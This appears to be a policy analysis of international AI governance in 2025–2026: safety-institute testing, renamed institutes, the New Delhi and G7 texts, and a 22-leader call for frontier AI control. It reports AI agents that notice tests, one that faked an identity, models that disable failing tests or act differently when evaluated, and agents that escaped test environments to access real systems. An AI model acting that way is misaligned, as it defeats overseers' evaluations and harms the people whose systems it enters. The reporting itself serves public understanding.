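Human reviewers passed an average of about 46% of one agent's attempts and 23% of the other's. In the earlier test of conversations, the best results had reached about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but Seah and colleagues thought it might mean that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. Their phrase for this, "greater safety challenges", is as bland as the wording of a declaration, but readers can judge the difficulty from the figures.

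### What the numbers leave open

In some tasks an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, so a pass rate of 23% does not mean that the agent did harm the other 77% of the time. The samples were also small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% in one language would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The choice of test matters even more. In the other part of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia had two more models attempt hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. Most changes to the models' settings, instructions and tools made little difference. The choice between two sets of puzzles mattered most, because one set was much harder. A government that wanted a reassuring result could therefore argue for a different test instead of arguing about adjectives.

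Nothing suggests that any institute did this. But none of the three exercises set out to measure whether a model would evade human control, and the published results protect the companies. Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not say which scored 73.7%, and Seah and colleagues named none of theirs. A minister who read the reports would learn that safeguards often fail, but not which companies' safeguards failed.

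An accidental finding was that some agents appeared to notice they were in a simulation. One of them created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while calling the task an "exercise" and advising responsible use. If agents treat a test as make-believe, both their failures and their passes are harder to interpret.

### Three bodies drop the word "safety"

The UK institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The change took civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope and gave affected people less opportunity to challenge its work, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance. That criticism probably concerns harms such as discrimination more than catastrophe. "Security" easily covers biological weapons and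 cyberattacks, and Britain had just complained that the Paris declaration neglected national security. The new name is therefore poor evidence that British officials had become less willing to discuss the gravest risks.

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An unsigned web page, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, dates the change to June 2025 and describes the new mission as promoting innovation and guarding against foreign regulation. This was a clearer departure, since neither "standards" nor "innovation" refers to danger.

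In December 2025, the members agreed in San Diego to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex noted the pattern in its headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The UK became coordinator and announced the name change in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and does not use the word "risk".

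| | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "A common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" | Recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do |
| Main work | Safety research, testing methods, common ways to interpret tests, inclusion and information sharing | The science of measurement and evaluation |
| Benefits it hoped for | Safe innovation, shared among countries at all stages of development | Public trust, adoption of AI, jobs and growth |
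| Lead | United States, as chair | United Kingdom, as coordinator |

The network was already working toward good testing methods in 2024, so it narrowed its work more than it replaced it. The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, although that is a guess. The US government had renamed its own institute six months earlier and was unlikely to want to belong to an international body for AI safety.

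### What the network wrote in 2026

In February 2026, the members published a set of open questions. One was whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that many tests only measure how well a model performs. The question was a surprisingly basic one to leave open, since the network had started out with a statement on risk assessment.

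In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that a computer can grade and gives sensible advice, such as keeping practice questions separate from those used for the final score. It does not discuss loss of control or catastrophic harm, though it mentions misuse in cyberattacks as one example of a reason to run a test.

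The guidance also excludes several kinds of test that matter most for grave risks. It leaves out propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do, and tests of agents, which measure how a model acts when it has tools. Loss of control depends partly on both. The guidance also omits attempts to break a model's safeguards and "uplift" studies, which could test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing people who use the model with people who have only an internet search. The members said they were starting with the tests that new evaluators would probably run first, and might cover the others later.

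Yet in a chapter on fixing faulty evaluations, the members wrote that models may cheat, for instance by disabling tests they are failing. They also wrote that models may behave differently when they see signs of being evaluated, and may notice those signs without mentioning them. These are among the behaviours that make researchers worry about misalignment. Ten members, including the United States, published this description under their network's name 17 months after the US government refused to sign a much vaguer text in Paris.

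This is the best evidence that technical bodies can write things that diplomats can't. They can do so because the sentences are advice on debugging, contain no word for severity, and will be read by hardly anyone outside the field.

### Governments, companies and the absence of China

Before the San Francisco meeting, The Future Society argued in *Safer together* that institutes could share knowledge, specialise in different risks and accept each other's test results, which would save companies from repeating tests in every country. It also warned that political shifts could end the cooperation.

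Political change has weakened the network without ending it. The United States helped run the 2024 trial but did not take part in the two larger exercises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* attributes this to a US withdrawal from joint testing and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh, because the United States has continued to help write methods even if it no longer joins the tests. The other institutes used software from the renamed US centre for the hacking puzzles, and the 2026 guidance builds heavily on a NIST document. NIST also announced the February text, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

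Governments also control the institutes' money. The UK had secured £100 million until 2030, while the US institute faced uncertain funding, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Unequal funding may give the richer institutes more influence over what the network studies.

The institutes also depend on companies because they need a developer's permission to test a model before its release. The US and UK institutes examined OpenAI's o1 during what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* called "a limited period of pre-deployment access". An institute that hopes for access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the most capable models are usually closed. Leading companies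 have since promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, access does not guarantee useful results.

China's absence has had some odd effects. In the multilingual test, Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and its reviewers judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless, including one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

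The larger drawback is that Chinese officials had no part in choosing the methods, so they can easily dismiss results they dislike, including results about Chinese models. Adding China might give the network more legitimacy, but the other members would probably share even less about weapons and hacking than they do now, so the network might have less to report.

### Observers, published methods and shared results

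One remedy is to let other countries take part without a full say. Scientists from governments outside the network attended the San Francisco meeting. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed tiers of membership, in which a core group would make the decisions. The Future Society suggested contact with the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and an AI cooperation centre that China runs with the BRICS countries. Observers could question a method before it becomes standard, but they would have little say in what the network later tests.

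Published methods help countries that will never be invited. The institutes put their multilingual prompts online with Moonshot, the open-source software that Singapore used to run the tests, and the UK institute has released its own testing software, Inspect. Any country with enough computing power can use these tools to repeat a test on an open-weight model and check the result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls Inspect's release only a partial safeguard, because the software gives nobody the authority to act on a finding.

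Access to results is harder to arrange. In July 2026, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, with only sensitive details withheld, such as those on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This could leave the public knowing least about the worst dangers. But an institute can publish a conclusion, such as that a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon, without the details behind it. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute, and they would have more reason to if several institutes had reached the same result separately.

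In the November 2026 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Government of the Netherlands, governments and companies gave the network a part in making results more comparable and accessible. The network's members had already agreed to focus next on tests of agents, which the July guidance had left out.

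## New Delhi and Evian, 2026: a very large summit and a very small one

In February 2026, India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi to hundreds of thousands of people, and 90 countries eventually endorsed its declaration. In June, France hosted the leaders of the seven G7 countries in Evian. All seven had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so comparing the two summits gives a rough idea of what changes when the group shrinks from 90 countries to seven.

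Very little changed between New Delhi and Evian. The seven leaders at Evian mentioned "potential risks" from AI, which the New Delhi endorsers had not, but they did not agree on a warning about catastrophic harm or loss of control.

### Ninety countries and the word "voluntary"

India released the declaration on 21 February with 88 endorsers: 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, for a total of 92.

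The New Delhi declaration had broader support than any earlier text in the summit series. The United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, all but Turkey endorsed it. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with seven in Paris.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". In the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Security aspects" could refer to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or stolen passwords. The endorsers also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. The Paris signatories had at least promised to keep addressing AI's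 risks to information.

Most of the declaration is about development, including affordable computing, skills, scientific research and the spread of useful applications. The endorsers "take note" of six voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy.

Governments had settled the wording before the summit. A draft dated 10 February, which EU officials circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as A, B and C. Its only other differences from the final text are small language corrections.

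After that, India concentrated on collecting signatories. On 20 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" on the text and that "we just want to maximize the numbers", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He said the Paris text had about 60 signatories and that he hoped for more than 80. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the government then delayed the release by a day to collect more.

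That goal gave India a reason to avoid contentious sentences, and endorsing the text took little effort. China is on the list, although *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

### Why Washington signed this time

The US delegation was no more interested in international rules than when it refused to sign in Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said its head, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

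The text had changed more since Paris than American policy had. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the United Nations or governance, and it omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. It mentions AI's demands on energy and natural resources only in a paragraph on efficiency. The endorsers also promised to respect "national sovereignty". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature shows some openness to voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

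Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints about the Paris statement, because the New Delhi text has even less on global governance and does not mention national security. Ministers could have cited the sentence on the security of AI systems, though it has little substance. Britain has now made the same choice as the United States on two vague texts, refusing the one in Paris and endorsing the one in New Delhi, which makes it more likely that Washington's position influenced the Paris refusal.

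### What India and developing countries gained

India gained investment and prestige. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and advanced technology over two years. Much of the money was Indian. The conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively, over longer periods. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips and minerals.

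Other developing countries gained a text about their own priorities and several offers of help, though the declaration itself included no funding. The leading AI companies promised to improve testing in under-represented languages. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the developing world by 2030. Kratsios announced new financing programmes and a technology branch of the Peace Corps, although these were meant to help countries import American technology.

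S. Krishnan, the Indian official who led the work on the declaration, defended this approach in an interview with Das and Grover (2026), *Voluntary pledges are more effective*. Krishnan said that signatories had expressed their intent to keep the pledges and that adherence was what mattered in the end. That is a fair point about pledges, but when a government only takes note of something, there is hardly anything for it to adhere to.

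Safety researchers were unhappy about what the official outcome left out. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took the American endorsement as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

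Industry leaders had been blunter than the governments. In New Delhi, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime. But the companies' commitments at the summit covered languages and data on how people use AI, and did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk, as Perrigo noted.

The text's silence on risk is more likely to have helped secure the American signature than to have served the development agenda. The head of the US delegation openly disliked talk of catastrophic risks, while a country that wants cheaper computing loses nothing if the same text mentions biological weapons. Kenya, Rwanda and India itself had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

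### Nine statements, none of them on AI

Before the G7 summit of 15–17 June, *G7 France*, a publication about the meeting, expected it to focus on improving AI safety and on strong international AI governance. A group of seven rich democracies seemed well suited to that.

France decided during the preparations not to seek a single final communiqué. It published separate documents on particular themes to avoid highlighting differences between the United States and its allies, according to diplomatic sources quoted by the Japanese news agency Kyodo and cited in Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged disagreements over climate change and the UN, but wanted to keep working with Washington so that the G7 would not become a "6+1". Canada also issued no communiqué when it hosted the summit in 2025.

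Readers of a general communiqué expect the usual subjects, so they notice when one is missing or when only six of the seven governments sign a paragraph. With separate documents, the host can choose subjects on which everyone agrees and publish nothing on the others. A government may not even need to object, because its expected objection influences the list of topics before anyone writes a draft. There is then no draft with disputed text in square brackets that could leak.

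Macron (2026) told reporters in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously. The statements covered geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, development partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online. Two contain passages on AI.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported, devotes most of one paragraph to frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", including in the financial sector. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate" and encouraged further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The paragraph does not indicate what the risks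 are or how bad they could be.

The leaders were far more direct about children. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they recognised that chatbots can undermine young people's well-being and safety. They called the ban on child sexual abuse material "non-negotiable" in the development of AI, and wrote that companies "must" detect and remove such images. Their ministers are to assess progress by the end of the year. So the seven governments could say that a harm was present and demand action when they agreed about it.

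*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders' support for "impartial evaluations and common standards" for AI models as if it applied to AI in general. The quote comes from the children's text, where the full sentence limits the purpose to judging the "impact on minors' safety".

### The lunch with the company heads

The main discussion of AI took place over a working lunch on the last day. Its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to Newsday (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, along with Meta's AI chief and the leaders of smaller companies from the other six G7 countries. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, said afterwards that participants had discussed several proposals and that "the consensus was we need something".

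None of the nine statements came from this session. Its results are known mainly from Macron's closing press conference, where he spoke for himself as host. He said that "a number of democracies" would build a platform to set common standards and share information on security, and that ministers would finish the work in September. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. But without a joint text, nobody can check how far the other leaders agreed.

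Macron went well beyond the nine statements, saying that the need for regulation had become clear, that it "must be undertaken on an international level", and that governments had to regulate frontier models better. Altman, also at the lunch, called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. In their joint paragraph, the leaders call for discussion and information sharing but do not mention regulation.

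Even so, Macron's warning was narrow. He said that frontier models might fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes, or of people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He did not mention models that act outside human direction, and a chair who speaks alone still raises only the risks the chair considers important.

| Text | In whose name | Names loss of control or misalignment? | Severity | Present, likely or possible? | Commitment |
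|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No | None | "Potential security aspects" | Voluntary projects |
| G7 statement on growth | Seven leaders | No | None | "Potential risks" | Ministers and experts to discuss and share information |
| G7 call on children | Seven leaders | No | None for AI as such | Present | Progress check by the end of the year; duties for companies |
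| Closing press conference | Macron | No | A possible "threat" to societies | Possible | A platform, with a meeting in September |

### "Trusted partners"

Many people at the lunch worried more about losing access to AI than about losing control of it. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for everyone, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The company told reporters it did not think the government's concern justified the step.

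Officials from several countries raised the matter with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. They suggested that Washington let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, a diplomatic source said in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. With better models, allies could build stronger defences against hacking by rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

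The leaders announced no agreement on the idea. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies. Macron expected progress on access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

### One objector, or a quarrel over access?

In the simple model, the least willing government limits how plain the wording can be, so seven of the 90 New Delhi endorsers should be able to agree on wording at least as plain as the full group's. The seven went slightly further, mentioning frontier AI and its "potential risks". But if reluctance had been widespread among the 90 countries, leaving out 83 of them should have made a bigger difference. The small gain suggests that at least one of the seven was also reluctant to accept plainer wording.

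The United States is the most likely objector. Kratsios had dismissed "speculative risks" in February, and Kyodo's sources said that France planned the summit's documents around differences with the United States. All seven G7 countries had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley in 2023, along with 21 other countries and the EU, but the United States had a different government then. This suggests that one firm objector can limit a statement more than the number of members does.

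Making endorsement voluntary does not always make a text franker. All 92 endorsers in New Delhi volunteered, but the text they endorsed contained no warnings. Voluntary endorsement helps only if the sponsors start with plain wording and are prepared to lose the governments that dislike it.

The quarrel over access may also explain the mild G7 wording. The six other governments wanted something from Washington that week. They were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026), but The National reported that the Europeans were expected to avoid the feud and lobby for trusted status. A joint warning that frontier models could cause a catastrophe would have been awkward for them because it would have supported the American case for restricting access to the models.

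The timing counts against this as the main explanation. The order came only three days before the leaders met, after France had given up the communiqué during the preparations and negotiators had spent months on the texts. Macron's interest in the models also did not stop him from calling for regulation on the same day he pressed for access. The quarrel probably affected the lunch more than it affected the nine statements, and it may have ended any chance of a late joint text on AI.

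The case against the United States has a gap too, because the American objection that reporters documented was about energy rather than catastrophic risk. When the G7's digital ministers met on 29 May, they acknowledged that AI "can be misused for malicious purposes", but US reservations weakened the section on the sustainability of data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the ministers mentioned AI's energy impact only in terms of consumption. This shows one member narrowing a text among seven, but France may simply have expected resistance on frontier AI and not tried.

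The US government had just cut off two frontier models on security grounds, so it did not think they were harmless. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". Washington was willing to act alone on a risk that it had not described in a joint text with its closest allies. Macron's planned platform did not require Washington to change its approach, because he had spoken of "a number of democracies" and of "several leaders" meeting in September, not of all seven.

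## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026

Three months after the Evian summit, 22 leaders published a short text on frontier AI without waiting for the US government. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as the high-level week of the UN General Assembly began. In fewer than 250 words, the leaders reported that AI systems had recently got around safety tests and broken into real systems. They used no word stronger than "serious" for the danger, and they asked for mandatory testing and raised the idea of a new international institution.

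### From a warning to a text in two weeks

The Call followed public warnings from people inside AI companies. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned on X about the speed of AI development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre responded that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. By 16 September, Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad and preparing to discuss AI at the UN.

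The recruiting was informal. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), describes a text message from Støre to Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada. Støre said Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The plan was still taking shape, so Carney probably agreed to the idea before seeing the final wording. In 2025, the G20's sherpas needed more than five days to settle a declaration. Speed is an advantage of open endorsement, but in this case it also means that outsiders don't know which governments commented on a draft.

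The signatories used their own names and titles. Most are heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Stubb and Støre encouraged leaders of other countries to join, with no deadline or conditions, but companies and campaign groups can't sign.

### Twenty countries, or 21, or 22

The published count of countries rose from 20 to 22 over four days, which looks like growth. On 21 September, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a press release, listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, with the European Commission among the names. The Dutch government published the text the next day, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) gave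 the same number of countries. On 24 September, the Future of Life Institute's president responded in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). By the institute's count, 22 countries had adopted the declaration that week.

All three figures can come from the original 22 names. Two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, so the names represent 20 countries and the Commission. Leaving out only von der Leyen gives 21, and counting every name as a country gives 22. A new signatory on 22 September would also explain the figure of 21, but none of these reports names one. The sponsors do not appear to have announced any additions since, so the original list is probably still current.

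The list is short despite wide interest in AI. That month, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An open list may need someone to keep working to add names, as India did for the New Delhi Declaration. Støre and Stubb also gathered names before they published, but an invitation at the bottom of a web page puts little pressure on anyone who missed the launch.

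### Who signed and who stayed away

Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain and Moldova. The others are Turkey, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Turkey's inclusion is surprising because it was the only Bletchley country that had joined neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration.

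Several of the most important AI countries are missing from the list. Stanciuc names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, and South Korea is also missing. Of the ten members of the AI safety institutes' network, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU are represented, the EU through the Commission.

The American position that week made it unlikely that the United States would sign the Call. The Future of Life Institute reported that President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". The Call proposed a new institution, which was incompatible with that position whatever adjective the leaders chose. Støre told the Journal that the American president seemed to care only about beating China.

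China's absence is harder to explain. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, and the Call's signatories proposed an institution to UN member states. The Chinese government may have disliked a text from a mostly Western group, or nobody may have asked it to sign.

France and Britain were pursuing their own plans. Around the time Støre was recruiting Carney, President Macron discussed AI regulation with Carney on the French islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon, and France asked the Security Council to take up the subject. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. A leader with a rival initiative has a reason not to sign someone else's, but neither government cited this.

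Britain has since made a direct agreement with Norway, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published on 12 November. In it, ministers agreed to explore cooperation on testing between the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, and to make international rules on advanced AI more compatible. The statement does not mention the Call. Britain can do part of what the signatories ask for without signing, so the fact that it has not signed is weak evidence that it disagrees with them about the danger.

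A government never has to refuse a statement that is left open for endorsement. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain attended the summit and then declined to sign, so reporters asked them why. The Call had no summit or closing ceremony, so a government could stay silent with almost no consequences.

### Plain about incidents, mild about severity

The plainest sentence in the Call describes recent events: "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". It also mentions systems that exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access. The Call followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments. Two days after the Call appeared, one of its signatories, the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

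At Bletchley, governments could write only of a "potential for" harm, because there was little to observe. In the Call, the leaders stated as fact, without "may" or "could", that systems had escaped safeguards. They described actions by AI systems, so readers can't take the statement to be only about criminals who misuse a chatbot. No earlier joint statement by national leaders in the summit series had treated the risk as present so directly.

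The Call is less clear about loss of control. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which implies that people might lose control of it, but they did not describe how that could happen or what would follow. They attributed the broader warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" to leading scientists and executives. They did not mention misalignment, although a system that evades a test may be an example of it.

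The Call describes the severity of AI risk in weaker terms than the Bletchley Declaration. It says frontier AI "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", with the final clause softening the claim, and it never uses the word "catastrophic". The leaders did describe real incidents, which readers can check more readily than an adjective. But the incidents so far had done limited damage, and a reader who knew nothing else about AI would not learn from the Call that some experts fear far worse.

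The signatories probably did not find stronger words unacceptable. Ten of the 20 countries had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The Finnish press release issued with the Call cites the UN Secretary-General's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks to humanity. So Stubb's office was willing to repeat the word "existential" in its own document when attributing it to someone else, but the Call does not use the word.

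The sponsors may have wanted a text that more leaders could sign later. For comparison, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal from 2025, warns of "unprecedented dangers" and of growing difficulty in keeping meaningful human control. Its organisers chose not to centre it on extinction because they expected most heads of state and organisations to refuse to sign such a text, and because they thought policymakers would find loss of control more concrete. Støre and Stubb did not give these reasons in their launch statements. If they chose "serious" to attract signatures, it gained them little, since none of the missing AI powers appears to have joined.

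### What the leaders asked for

How plainly a text describes a danger doesn't determine how much its signatories want done about it. The Bletchley governments used a strong word for the danger but proposed hardly any remedy, while the Call uses a weaker word and makes more ambitious requests of three groups.

| Who should act | What the leaders asked for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Who enforces the testing, and what happens if a model fails |
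| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and evaluation in every region | Which incidents count, who receives the reports and who pays |
| UN member states | To explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed | Which thresholds, who measures them and what the states would do when they met |

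The requests could work together. For example, governments might agree on a threshold for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. If independent evaluators found before release that a new model could do this, its developer's government would tell the others. The institution would then check the result and call a meeting, where governments could ask the developer to delay the release or strengthen its safeguards.

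The process can't start unless evaluators get enough access to the model. It also needs an agreed threshold, so the Call's most specific idea depends on work that ministers planned in Seoul and governments have not finished.

The call for "mandatory" testing is also less firm than the word suggests, because the leaders asked companies to develop the testing protocols, and a company can drop a rule it has imposed on itself. Only a government can make testing compulsory, and none of the signatories promised a law. The text has no budget or dates.

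News reports made the requests sound stronger than they were. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), said leaders had urged "binding safety measures". A summary from the Norwegian news agency NTB described an institution that could summon states that cross the limits, as a court would. Under the Call, states would simply meet when a threshold is crossed.

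The leaders' shared text asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution. Stubb went further in his own statement in the Finnish press release, urging UN members to act so that institutions with these powers would exist.

The sponsors did not ask for a slowdown. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, report, however, that the heads of several of the largest AI companies had recently called for one, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the Norwegian version of Stubb's statement, countries can compete, cooperate or slow development, and Stubb prefers cooperation. The Finnish version gives the third option as "withdraw". Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control, but the Call contains no request about pace.

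### Too weak, too strong

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but said they were not enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities and bar from its market any company that could not meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted executives to face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm.

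Individual countries could act on much of this list alone. Germany or Canada could pass a liability law without American consent. The Call asked governments to develop common standards and share incident reports, but not to pass laws. Aguirre's demands are therefore a fair challenge to leaders who wrote that governments "must act now".

The institute's policy director replied directly to the Call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build more capable AI. The Call's omission of such limits is significant because, if AI speeds up its own development, a model might pass a threshold and be followed by a stronger one before governments have arranged a meeting.

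The US government considered any step toward global governance too strong. Milder doubts appeared in Norway itself. By October, the Norwegian government was preparing a new AI safety strategy. In *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, Urke (2026) reported researchers' warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, but also the view that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology. The Call's signatories did not have to answer that question, because they could endorse "common standards" without saying how strict the standards should be.

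### Whether a varied group answers the charge of exclusion

The Journal's reporters described the wider push for controls as the work of "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers". That description fits Støre's first contacts better than the final list, which includes Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and two Gulf monarchies. The group is neither wholly Western nor a coalition of democracies.

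The group's variety does not seem to have weakened the warning, since the leaders kept the unhedged sentence about AI systems evading safeguards, but it may have shaped the rest of the text. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they asked for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Both points respond to a common complaint from developing countries that talk of safety can become a reason to keep technology from them. The Call does not mention the danger of AI as a tool of repression, which a group that included Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates would probably have found harder to write about.

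The group falls short of Eckersley's formula of the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable on the first and last criteria. It lacks the two leading AI powers, and it includes no country from Latin America, South Asia or the Pacific islands and none of the world's poorest countries. Kenya's and South Africa's signatures show that their presidents accepted the text, but not that they helped to write it.

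The third request is the better answer to the charge of exclusion. In it, the leaders asked all UN member states to consider an institution built on existing mechanisms, and did not claim a right to set rules for everyone. This gives the excluded countries a say later, when it would matter more than a say over a 250-word warning. It also gives governments that oppose the idea a chance to block or weaken it.

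### Companies in countries that did not sign

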